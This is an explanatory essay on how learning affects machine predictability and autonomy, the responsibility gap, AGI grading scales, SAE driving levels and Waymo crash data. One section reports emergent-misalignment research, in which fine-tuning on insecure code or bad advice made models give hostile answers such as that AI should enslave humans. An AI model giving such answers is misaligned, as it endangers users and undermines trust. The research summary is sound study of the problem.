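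A manufacturer who sells a thousand copies can forecast this share quite accurately. About 200 will fall into the third row, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 13, so the number will almost certainly lie between 160 and 240. But for any single copy, her best guess is that it will settle on A, and she will be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If she can read the copy's record, the first two results are enough to show what it will settle on in 70% of cases.

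The program contains no random element, so two copies with the same history will make the same choice. Copies differ only because of their experience, which is an example of Boden's first aspect of control. Keeping a log of what a machine has learned from is therefore one of the easiest ways to make it more predictable.

### Predicting actions and predicting results

Designers can help the unlucky copies by making every copy try an option at random on one turn in twenty. Each copy will then keep learning about both options, its averages will approach 0.6 and 0.5, and in the long run it will favour A. The manufacturer can now predict which option every copy will come to favour, but she can no longer predict every choice, even with the full record, because some choices are random.

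A change to a machine can make its results more predictable but its individual actions less predictable. An amateur playing a strong chess program, for example, can be almost sure of losing, but she can't predict which moves will beat her. If she could, she would play as well as the program does. Conversely, a robot that always bets on red at roulette acts predictably, but nobody can predict how much money it will have at midnight.

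Predicting the result is enough for a chess program, because nobody is affected by which moves it uses to win. But when a machine moves among people, how it gets the result matters too. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that changes its walking style to improve its performance. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then it runs into a child. Its designers could have predicted that its battery would last longer without predicting that it would gallop.

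### Unpredictable machines that never learn

Some machines are hard to predict even when they are not learning. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A model that is no longer learning can therefore answer the same question differently each time. Complicated surroundings can also make behavior hard to predict, as when uneven ground makes Herbert Simon's ant take a winding path home.

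Machines can also surprise their owners by reacting to one another. Suppose two online shops sell the same rare book. One shop's program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other's charges 30% more. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, so a book that starts at $20 costs about $3,100 after twenty rounds. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each owner knows only their own program's rule.

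A machine can be unpredictable even when it is deterministic and an observer knows its only rule. For example, suppose a program repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). On average, a small error in the starting number doubles at each step. An observer who knows the starting number to within a millionth will be unable to predict *x* after about twenty steps, because 2^20 is about a million.

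Learning can also make behaviour *more* predictable. In an office where everyone arrives at nine, any decent learning program will soon send the lifts to the ground floor just before nine, whatever it did in its first week. Riegler gives the similar example of a horse, a wild and partly unpredictable animal that people trained as a means of transport. A rider now has a much better idea of what it will do.

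### Narrow training with broad effects

Recent evidence from *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, shows that learned behaviour can spread in unexpected ways. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature*. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave *misaligned* (harmful or hostile) answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, suggesting, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

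*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The model therefore seems to have learned from the circumstances in which the assistant wrote bad code, as well as from the code.

Other researchers have since found what Betley and colleagues call *emergent misalignment* with different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces it in GPT-4o with insecure code and extends it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for developers to find in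 training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that similar fine-tuning substantially raised misalignment on a separate set of multiple-choice questions.

The effect does not always occur, though. In *Activation Oracles*, researchers fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or enthusiasm for extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. Only one model became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 percentage points). The researchers conclude that the chat data suppressed the effect, although training the same models on the harmful advice alone would have made the comparison stronger.

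In the largest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also question how researchers measure the effect. They point out that many studies use only a few dozen questions, or even fewer than ten. Another AI model grades the answers, and the results depend on which model grades them and on the cut-off score. A model that has become worse at everything can also look misaligned.

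To deal with these problems, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen sets of training data and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They collected ten answers to each open-ended prompt, because a model's answers vary by chance, and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For twelve of the thirteen sets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no effect, so the bad answers must have made the difference. They trained each model only once on each set, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

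They found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An overall rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular model will do, much as the 27% in the two-option example is a poor predictor of what a particular copy will do.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned, another is that the model responds to the intention implied by the data, and a third attributes the effects to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues say that nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because their supporters used different models, data and training methods. Until somebody does, developers can't reliably predict which effects a new dataset will have, so they have to test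 for behaviour that seems unrelated to the training.

All of these models learned before the tests and did not change during them, so developers could at least repeat a test on the same model. A machine that learns in use could change in a similar way after its last test.

### Whether learning makes a machine more autonomous

Russell and Norvig's textbook describes an agent as autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it learns from its own experience rather than on knowledge its designer built in. This view is attractive because built-in knowledge works only while the designer's assumptions hold. A vacuum cleaner with a built-in map of the living room stops working properly when its owner moves the sofa, while one that learns the layout can adjust without a new map.

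This is partly right as an account of self-sufficiency. Learning often makes a machine more competent, but self-sufficiency depends on whether the machine can do the job, and experience is only one way of getting there. A copy of the simple learner that has settled on B relies entirely on its own experience, yet it does worse than a machine that chooses A without any experience because its designer told it to. The second machine needs no more help than the first.

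Russell and Norvig's definition works less well as an account of self-directedness. It counts a spam filter as more autonomous than an older cruise missile, because the filter learns from every message its user marks and the missile learns nothing. But the user can correct the filter or switch it off at any time, while nobody can overrule the missile after launch. If autonomy means freedom from outside control, the missile is the more autonomous of the two.

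A machine can follow rules that nobody wrote without controlling itself. Matthias says that designers gradually transfer control to the machine, and shortly afterwards that they transfer part of it to the environment. The second description is usually better. A lift system that adapts to its passengers depends less on its programmer's decisions, but the passengers now influence what it does, and a few of them could deliberately teach it to wait on an empty floor.

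The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) counts the ability to shape one's own operating principles through learning as part of autonomy, and argues that this ability significantly disconnects AI from human control. It does weaken control that depends on predicting what a machine will do next. But predicting something is different from controlling it. A rider can stop her horse without knowing where it will put its feet, while someone who has fired a shell may be able to predict where it will land but can't change its course.

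Riegler distinguishes a machine that finds its own way to a goal its designers set from one with *emerging autonomy*, which develops its own laws of behaviour. He thinks the second kind will have goals completely independent of human goals, so people will no longer be able to instruct it. His comparison with domestic animals suggests a less extreme conclusion. Jared Diamond, whom he cites, counted only 14 domesticated species among 148 species of mammal, so many animals did prove too difficult to domesticate. But the domesticated species were also autonomous learners, and a horse obeys its rider because it has learned to. Whether learning frees a machine from human control depends on what it learns and who teaches it.

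### The responsibility gap

Matthias's main concern is what happens to responsibility when nobody can predict a machine. His argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect and so gives her control. She answers for what happens while the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
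3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or check its behaviour well enough.
4. Supervision often can't make up for this. The machine may be too fast, have better information than its supervisor, or be there because no expert is available.
5. People won't give up such machines, because fixed programs can't do the same work.

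So there will be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible in the traditional way. Matthias calls this the *responsibility gap*. His argument also assumes that blaming the machine wouldn't fill the gap, an assumption he hardly discusses.

He illustrates the second premise with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using an ordinary candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument in terms of growing complexity and shrinking direct control, without mentioning learning. That broader version would also cover the two bookshops, whose programs never learn.

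The third premise is the most open to attack, because designers can limit a machine without predicting everything it does. In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen that particular delay, but it could have written a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the software has learned. A speed limit would likewise have restrained the galloping robot dog. Designers can guard only against dangers they think of, as Matthias could reply, but courts already ask whether a manufacturer should have thought of a danger, and they can ask the same about machines that learn.

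His example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer is weaker still. The program's designers chose to accept more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. They understood this trade-off and controlled it. A chemical test with the same error rates would raise the same questions, even though it involves no learning.

The two-option example suggests another objection. A manufacturer who knows that about 27% of her machines will settle on the worse option knows something relevant about the harm, even though she can't say which machines will cause it. Matthias considers this in a footnote and replies that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. But responsibility rarely requires a guarantee. A company that sells a thousand ladders, knowing that twenty have cracked rungs, is responsible for the resulting falls even if it doesn't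 know which twenty.

The ladder company behaved badly, but responsibility is harder to assign when everyone behaved well. Suppose a hospital uses a learning machine that saves far more patients than it harms. The Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that deciding to take a risk may not be enough to make someone morally responsible if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless. This supports a narrower version of Matthias's responsibility gap that is easier to defend.

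But these harms now look like ordinary accidents. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. The vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He would have to explain why it is any different when a well-made learning machine falls into the same hole. The best explanation may be the number of cases. Insurance and taxes can spread the cost of occasional bad luck, but if machines make a large share of important decisions, it could become normal for nobody to be at fault when someone gets hurt.

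Gong (2025) tries to close the gap by looking at an earlier decision. When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to those who voluntarily did what made the situation uncontrollable and expected to benefit personally. People reason similarly about a drunk driver, who may have had no control at the moment of the crash but chose to drink. Gong claims that at least one person meets both conditions in every responsibility gap.

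That seems doubtful if "personal benefit" has its usual meaning. A volunteer doctor who installs the cancer program in a poor rural clinic gains nothing from it herself. Gong could point to the company that supplied the program, but it may have done so for free. The proposal is more convincing as a rule about who should pay. It can be fair for those who profit from a risk to compensate the people it harms, even if they are not to blame for the harm.

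*The ethics of autonomous technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. The crash in Tempe supports the first claim, because investigators traced it to the operator and to decisions at Uber. Many people had partial control, which makes responsibility difficult to divide but doesn't mean that nobody was responsible.

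Matthias later put more emphasis on power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap requires taking on the big technology companies and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If they are the obstacle, there are people to hold responsible, and the difficulty is holding them accountable.

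## Autonomy at one task and autonomy across many

Matthias's lifts carry passengers and his medical program looks for lung cancer, so people know what task to judge each one on. A machine that performs many tasks is harder to judge, so it helps to start with a definition of autonomy at a single task. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, calls an agent autonomous with respect to a task T if it can translate a request to perform T into a sequence of actions that fulfils the request, without the user stepping in. A driverless taxi, for example, has to turn "take me to the airport" into thousands of small adjustments to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

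The agent only has to perform well enough, not find the best possible actions, which may be out of reach when it has incomplete information and limited computing power. Molina also treats the variety of situations in which a machine performs well enough as part of its autonomy. A car that can drive itself both on a clear motorway and in a crowded city centre is more autonomous than one that can do so only on the motorway.

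These two points make it possible to extend the definition to many tasks. Let p(T, c) be the chance that a machine completes task T in conditions c without help, and let r(T, c) be the reliability that people need there. The machine is autonomous over a set S of tasks and conditions if

p(T, c) ≥ r(T, c) for every pair (T, c) in S.

A machine has *task-specific autonomy* if S contains one kind of task inside an *operating domain*, the places, conditions and situations for which people designed and approved the machine. It has *general autonomy* if S contains many kinds of task, including some that its designers did not foresee. (*An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) borrows the phrase "general autonomy" from psychology to mean optional activities such as entertaining oneself.) Nobody can list all of S for a generally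 autonomous machine, so nobody can check the inequality pair by pair.

Molina's definition is mainly about self-sufficiency. It allows an autonomous system to refuse a request that conflicts with goals its developers built in, such as a passenger's request that a car ignore traffic laws. A machine can therefore meet the definition while deciding very little about what it does.

### What the thermostat shows

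A thermostat also meets Molina's definition. It fulfils the request to keep a room at 21 °C by comparing the room's temperature with that number and switching the heater on or off. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task and context are narrow enough. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by describing the task more narrowly instead of improving the machine. If her inspection drone keeps failing in the wind, she can truthfully call it autonomous at inspecting bridges in still air. If it also fails in shadow, she can call it autonomous at inspecting bridges in still air at noon.

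A claim that a machine is autonomous at one task is therefore of little use until one knows how much work the task involves. One measure of this is what Molina calls the *abstraction gap*, the distance between the user's request and the elementary actions that fulfil it. A wider gap means the machine does more of the work of turning the request into actions. The gap is tiny for the thermostat and wide for the taxi.

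The thermostat also suggests an argument that task-specific autonomy doesn't add up to general autonomy:

1. Any machine that does something reliably is autonomous at some task, if the task is narrow enough.
2. So autonomy at one task doesn't by itself show autonomy at any other.
3. A collection of task-specific machines covers only the tasks that somebody foresaw.
4. General autonomy includes tasks that nobody foresaw.
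5. So no collection of task-specific machines is, merely as a collection, generally autonomous.

A thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner and a robot lawnmower can each do their own job in a house. But if the owner is expecting a guest with a broken leg, somebody still has to realise that the guest needs a bed on the ground floor and a clear path to the bathroom.

Combined machines can do things that their parts can't. Molina describes a driverless car as two agents, one that plans the route and one that controls the steering and pedals, and neither could take anyone to the airport alone. A good enough program could likewise coordinate the specialised machines in the house. But to run the house for any guest, it would have to translate requests nobody had foreseen, so most of the general ability would be in that program. The argument limits what one can infer from a list of skills, but it doesn't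 rule out building a general machine from specialised parts.

### Range, reliability and freedom from control

The range of tasks a machine can do should be considered separately from its reliability, as two imaginary machines illustrate. Machine A succeeds 99.9% of the time at one of a hundred tasks and never at the other 99. Machine B succeeds 80% of the time at each of the hundred.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
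|---|---|---|
| Tasks at which it ever succeeds | 1 | 100 |
| Success rate if all 100 tasks are equally common | About 1% | 80% |
| Success rate at A's one task | 99.9% | 80% |
| Chance of completing five such tasks in a row | 0.999^5 ≈ 99.5% | 0.8^5 ≈ 33% |

B can do far more tasks than A. But if a job has five steps and every step has to succeed, B completes it only a third of the time. An owner who left B working overnight would usually find the job unfinished or wrong, so she can leave only A unsupervised. Even then, someone has to make sure A isn't given any of the other 99 tasks, since it fails at all of them.

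B would do better if it could recognise its own failures and try again. Suppose that it notices half of them, that failed attempts do no damage and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. An attempt then succeeds 80% of the time, fails visibly 10% of the time and fails unnoticed 10% of the time. If B repeats a step after every visible failure, the step eventually turns out right with probability

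0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9 ≈ 89%,

and five steps turn out right with probability (8/9)^5 ≈ 55%. Further attempts can't improve on this, because B never repeats a step that it wrongly believes it has completed. If B noticed every failure, it could finish every job given enough time.

A machine's range and reliability don't determine how much freedom its owner gives it. She might let B make payments without asking but require A to wait for a signature every time. She would then be trusting B too much and probably relying on A too little.

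### Two ways of grading AI systems

Researchers have developed several scales for AI systems that distinguish between some of these qualities. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents in a way meant to help people regulate them.

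| | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Two classes, narrow and general | Levels 0 to 5, from no tasks to all human cognitive tasks |
| Quality of performance | Levels 0 to 5, mostly by comparison with skilled adults | No separate scale |
| Autonomy | Levels 0 to 5, by the role the AI plays | Levels 0 to 5, by how much the AI does without direction |
| Power to change its surroundings | No scale | Levels 0 to 5 |
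| Complexity of goals | No scale | Levels 0 to 5 |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at the highest level of performance but class it as narrow AI because it does only one task. They say that even a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions would probably be narrow AI. In their scheme, greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy feasible, but people may still prefer a lower level, as when someone learning to drive needs a car that doesn't drive itself.

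The performance levels in "Levels of AGI" don't measure whether a system is reliable enough to leave unsupervised. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, but that adult's success rate depends on the task. Being right four times in five might make someone one of the country's best election forecasters, but it would be unacceptable for a night porter to lock the door only four nights in five.

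Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two classes of generality, because people need to know how general an agent is to predict its effects. Their levels run from mastering a single game, through related tasks such as a set of board games, to most and finally all kinds of human cognitive work. They give a Waymo driverless taxi level 4 for autonomy and level 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model that could use tools, gets level 3 for both. A single scale couldn't show that the taxi is more autonomous but less general than the language model.

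Their scales overlap in places, however. An agent at autonomy level 1 can do a single task by itself, at level 2 it can do "a range" of tasks, and at level 3 it can do most of them, which sounds like a measure of range. But AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, gets level 3 for autonomy, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are presumably counting tasks within the game. They also write that more general agents can set their own objectives across domains. But setting objectives is part of self-directedness, and a machine could handle many kinds of task without setting its own objectives.

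Their other main addition, *efficacy*, is an agent's power to change its surroundings, and it is higher for agents that act directly on the physical world. It doesn't measure reliability either. A surgical robot that could operate without a surgeon would have high efficacy even if it often cut in the wrong place. None of the four scales would clearly show that A, unlike B, is safe to leave unsupervised.

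It is easy to confuse the range of tasks a system can do with how well it does them. *Defining AI Agents* describes Morris and colleagues' performance levels as degrees of generality, although it reports the criticism that they treat generality as all or nothing. Range is also hard to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* credits Morris and colleagues with being explicit about where autonomy belongs, but says that no established procedure determines which tests to use or how to revise the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)*, which builds on their work, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

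### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right that generality comes in degrees, general autonomy might just be task-specific autonomy applied to more tasks. One can test this idea by asking whether narrow machines already have, to a lesser degree, the abilities that a general machine seems to need.

A general machine has to break down vague requests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe planning as a hierarchy that runs from broad goals through more specific subgoals to executable actions. They reserve their highest level of goal complexity for agents that can also interpret underspecified objectives. A self-driving taxi does some of this when it turns a destination into a route and the route into movements of the wheel, but every trip breaks down into the same few kinds of step and has a clear end. An AI agent asked to "tidy up the customer records"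 has to decide whether two similar entries belong to the same person, whether to merge or delete them, and when the records are tidy enough.

The last of these decisions creates a problem for Molina's definition, under which an agent counts as autonomous only if its actions successfully fulfil the request. Engineers choose the measure of success in advance for each class of tasks. They can't do so for a task they didn't foresee, so the user or the agent has to supply the measure. This seems to be more than a wider abstraction gap, although the user can still leave more or less of the measure open.

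The need to rank competing goals is weaker evidence for a difference in kind. A Waymo taxi has to balance safety, speed and comfort, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it the same level of goal complexity as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A wider range of tasks does increase the number of possible conflicts. *n* goals form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 goals form 3 pairs and 100 goals form 4,950. Designers can discuss three conflicts and write down which goal takes priority in each. With thousands, they have to give the machine general principles and hope that these work for conflicts nobody discussed, such as when a privacy rule requires the agent to delete an address that the accountants need for an audit.

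Morris and colleagues emphasize *metacognitive* abilities, which concern an agent's own thinking and skills. They regard learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality. Knowing when to ask for help can be part of self-sufficiency. B's owner could not leave it alone because it did not notice its failures, and people everyone considers autonomous also depend on others. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a Navy SEAL, who relies on his teammates for work that nobody could do alone.

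Narrow machines can have a simple version of this ability. Molina describes a traffic-light controller that changes the lights within set time limits, while a second program monitors the queues and adjusts the limits when the queues grow too long. The engineers knew in advance that long queues meant trouble, just as the drone's engineers knew to measure the wind. Nobody has chosen such a sign for an unforeseen task, so the machine has to estimate its own chance of success.

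Such estimates are *calibrated* if they are right on average, so that a machine succeeds at 80% of the jobs to which it gives an 80% chance. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because B would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every job an 80% chance, but its owner would learn nothing about which jobs to check. She needs estimates that are high for the jobs B will get right and low for the others. The ability to make such estimates is a matter of degree, but adding tasks to B's list wouldn't make it any better at judging the next one.

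Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, would measure progress by how much complexity, novelty and flexibility a system can handle, which gives a way to compare degrees of autonomy without counting tasks. A better system copes with more variation in lighting, distance and time limits, works in both air and water, or finds an analogy between two different subjects. Gomila and Müller distrust contests such as driverless-car races and robot football because engineers can win them with tricks that work only for the contest.

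This seems the best version of the view that the difference is one of degree, but it no longer treats general autonomy as a longer list of tasks. A tourist who memorises more of a phrasebook can say more things, but she still can't put together a sentence that isn't in it, as someone who speaks even poor French can. People speak French better or worse, but this doesn't depend on how many phrases they have memorised. Similarly, general autonomy can come in degrees if it depends on how well a machine deals with new tasks.

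Gomila and Müller also warn that a system that uses its knowledge flexibly may have to be somewhat unpredictable, while engineers want systems to be robust and reliable. If so, some steps towards B's range would mean losing some of A's reliability.

### Evidence for tasks that nobody listed

Owners need evidence of reliability as well as reliability itself, and this is where range makes the most practical difference. Suppose A's owner wants to know that it fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts. If its true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be less than

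0.999^3000 ≈ 5%.

So 3,000 attempts without a failure, in conditions like those in which she will use the machine, would be fairly good evidence. Testing a machine to the same standard on each of a hundred tasks would take 300,000 attempts, which is much more work but of the same kind.

There are no test results for a task that nobody foresaw, so the evidence has to be an argument that success at the tested tasks predicts success at this one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that general-purpose agents may behave unexpectedly because people use them in contexts nobody anticipated, and may carry risks from one area into another.

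Morris and colleagues accept that nobody could list every task a sufficiently general system might do, so they propose a "living benchmark", a set of tests to which people keep adding new tasks. A system that passed most of them, including the new ones, would count as general for practical purposes. They expect any remaining failures to be too specialised or atypical to matter.

This rule is sensible for classifying systems, since people also fail at many tasks. It is much less reassuring as a rule about safety, because a situation too unusual to affect a test score can still kill someone. The benchmark can provide indirect evidence, since a system that does well on tasks its developers had never seen has shown some ability to deal with novelty. That evidence is stronger when the next task closely resembles the new ones in the test.

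Someone who thinks the difference is only a matter of degree can reply that narrow machines face the same problem. Uber's car had one task, and it still met a situation in Tempe that its software couldn't handle. No list of what might happen on a single street is complete. This reply is strong, and it means that limiting a machine to an operating domain never removes the need to infer from tested cases how it will behave in untested ones.

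Designers of a narrow machine can often limit the damage from its mistakes by shrinking its operating domain and giving it a fallback. A driverless taxi that can't make sense of the road can usually slow down and pull over. Finding one fallback is much harder for an agent that does many kinds of task. It can safely stop halfway through writing a letter, but not after it has taken money out of one account and before it has paid it into another. A programmer who foresees this problem can make sure that either both steps happen or neither does. For unforeseen tasks, the agent would have to work out for itself how to stop safely.

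### What became of the Atari result

Not long ago, it was reasonable to doubt that one network could do many tasks. In a 2020 chapter on autonomy, Wheeler claimed that single networks generally did not perform well across multiple tasks, even within the same domain. His main example was DeepMind's 2015 work on 49 Atari games, which used one general method to train a separate network for each game.

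One obstacle to training a single network on all the games was catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new game changes the weights that hold older skills. The other was that the games' different rules would interfere with one another if the network learned them all together. For example, moving towards a falling object may win points in one game and lose a life in another. Researchers had tried chaining separate networks so that each could pass useful information to later ones, but the model kept growing until it became unmanageable.

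General-purpose language models have since overturned the claim as Wheeler stated it. Developers train a single network on an enormous mixture of text, and the same weights are used to translate text, write essays and write computer programs. Mixing the material also reduces forgetting, because the network doesn't have to be trained on one subject entirely before another. By September 2023, Morris and colleagues considered the leading language models competent at short essays and simple programming, but still "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that rating is out of date.

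The difficulty of learning one task after another has not disappeared in the same way. Developers mostly avoid it by freezing a model's weights before release and letting agents keep notes instead. Molina uses *continual learning* to mean the ability to improve throughout a working life without losing earlier skills, which the Atari networks lacked. Further training of a finished model can still affect its behavior on unrelated subjects, as Betley and colleagues found when they trained models on insecure code.

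Wheeler's underlying worry was whether machines on roads, on battlefields and in operating theatres could generalise well enough for people to hand over control. A network that can attempt many tasks doesn't settle that, because it may still do them unreliably. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals from the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, compared with the effort people need for them. Longer tasks usually have more steps, so an agent that rarely fails at five-minute tasks may still fail often at five-hour ones.

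## Driverless cars and drones inside a set operating domain

People can let a machine work alone before it can cope with everything, as long as its designers keep it to conditions in which it copes well. For cars, the usual vocabulary for describing those conditions comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from SAE International, a professional body of engineers. The standard, known as J3016, also defines the levels 0 to 5 that carmakers and regulators use.

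### How J3016 divides up driving

J3016 distinguishes three types of effort in driving. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort means manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding when to overtake. Operational effort consists of split-second reactions.

The *dynamic driving task* covers only the tactical and operational parts of driving. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. The definition explicitly excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints. A car can therefore perform the whole task without choosing where it goes.

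In a taxi fleet, software may also choose times, routes and destinations. J3016 allows for this, but adds that the software serves purposes set by whoever dispatches the cars. If the software sends an empty taxi to a stadium before a match ends, it has chosen an intermediate goal, but the company's goal of finding passengers hasn't changed.

*Operational design domain* is J3016's term for a system's operating domain. It can include places, weather, times of day, speeds and types of road. One example in J3016 is a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight and along specified roads. All the conditions must hold at once, so the truck is outside its domain at midnight even on a specified road.

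The *fallback* is the response when something breaks or the car leaves its domain. At level 3, the system alerts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. A level 4 taxi with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, park on the hard shoulder and call for help.

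| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who performs the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A person, with support from the system | A person | Limited |
| 3 | The system | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domains. Even a level 5 car may have to stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, because a person couldn't drive there either. A company could also keep a level 5 car inside the United States for legal reasons without changing its level, since the car would still be able to drive itself elsewhere.

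SAE International acknowledges that this scale combines two separate things, the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role. The driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades are at level 4, and so is a driverless taxi in a busy city. A level 3 car that handles open roads in bad weather may need much better technology than the shuttles. J3016 therefore treats the levels as names for different arrangements and warns against reading a higher number as better or more sophisticated.

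A level is also weak evidence of what a car can do. The manufacturer assigns it according to the design, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively verify the level. A car designed for level 5 would keep that level even if it came to a road it couldn't handle.

SAE International's 2026 edition, published in September, has clearer short descriptions of the automation levels. Level 4, formerly "high driving automation", is now "automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The new wording is clumsy, but buyers can see from it that there are conditions to ask about.

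### The advice against "autonomous"

The 2021 edition of SAE J3016 advises against using the term "autonomous". According to SAE International, robotics researchers used the word for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", which covers both self-directedness and self-sufficiency. The word later became a loose synonym for "automated", which hid whether a car depended on anyone else. SAE would call a car "cooperative" if it needs to communicate with outside entities for important functions such as collecting data. SAE also argues that autonomy in law means self-government, while even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

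The complaint about communication concerns self-sufficiency, and the one about self-government concerns self-directedness. Both are fair when "autonomous" is used without qualification. But it is not misleading to describe a car that needs outside help as autonomous from a driver with respect to steering. The advice has had little effect on the industry. Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxis, still describes its operations as "fully autonomous".

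### Waymo's taxis in 2026

In early September, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was gradually opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

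The company's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, whoever was at fault. If *h* is the number expected of human drivers, then

0.82 × *h* = 841, so *h* ≈ 1,026.

Waymo's cars were therefore in about 185 such crashes. That is roughly 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for people.

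Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, but this figure rests on far fewer events. When its cars were driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days, a reduction of 92%. This implies that human drivers have one such crash roughly every 4 to 5 million miles, or about 60 over the 270 million miles that Waymo analysed. A 95% reduction would leave Waymo with about 3. A count of 3 could easily come from a true average as low as 0.6 or as high as 8.8, so the real reduction might be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths alone are too few to support a comparison. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three deaths over the same distance.

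Waymo made the measurements itself, although others have checked parts of the work. According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also cites analysts who object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo makes the comparison fairer by using human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, but the result still applies only to that kind of driving.

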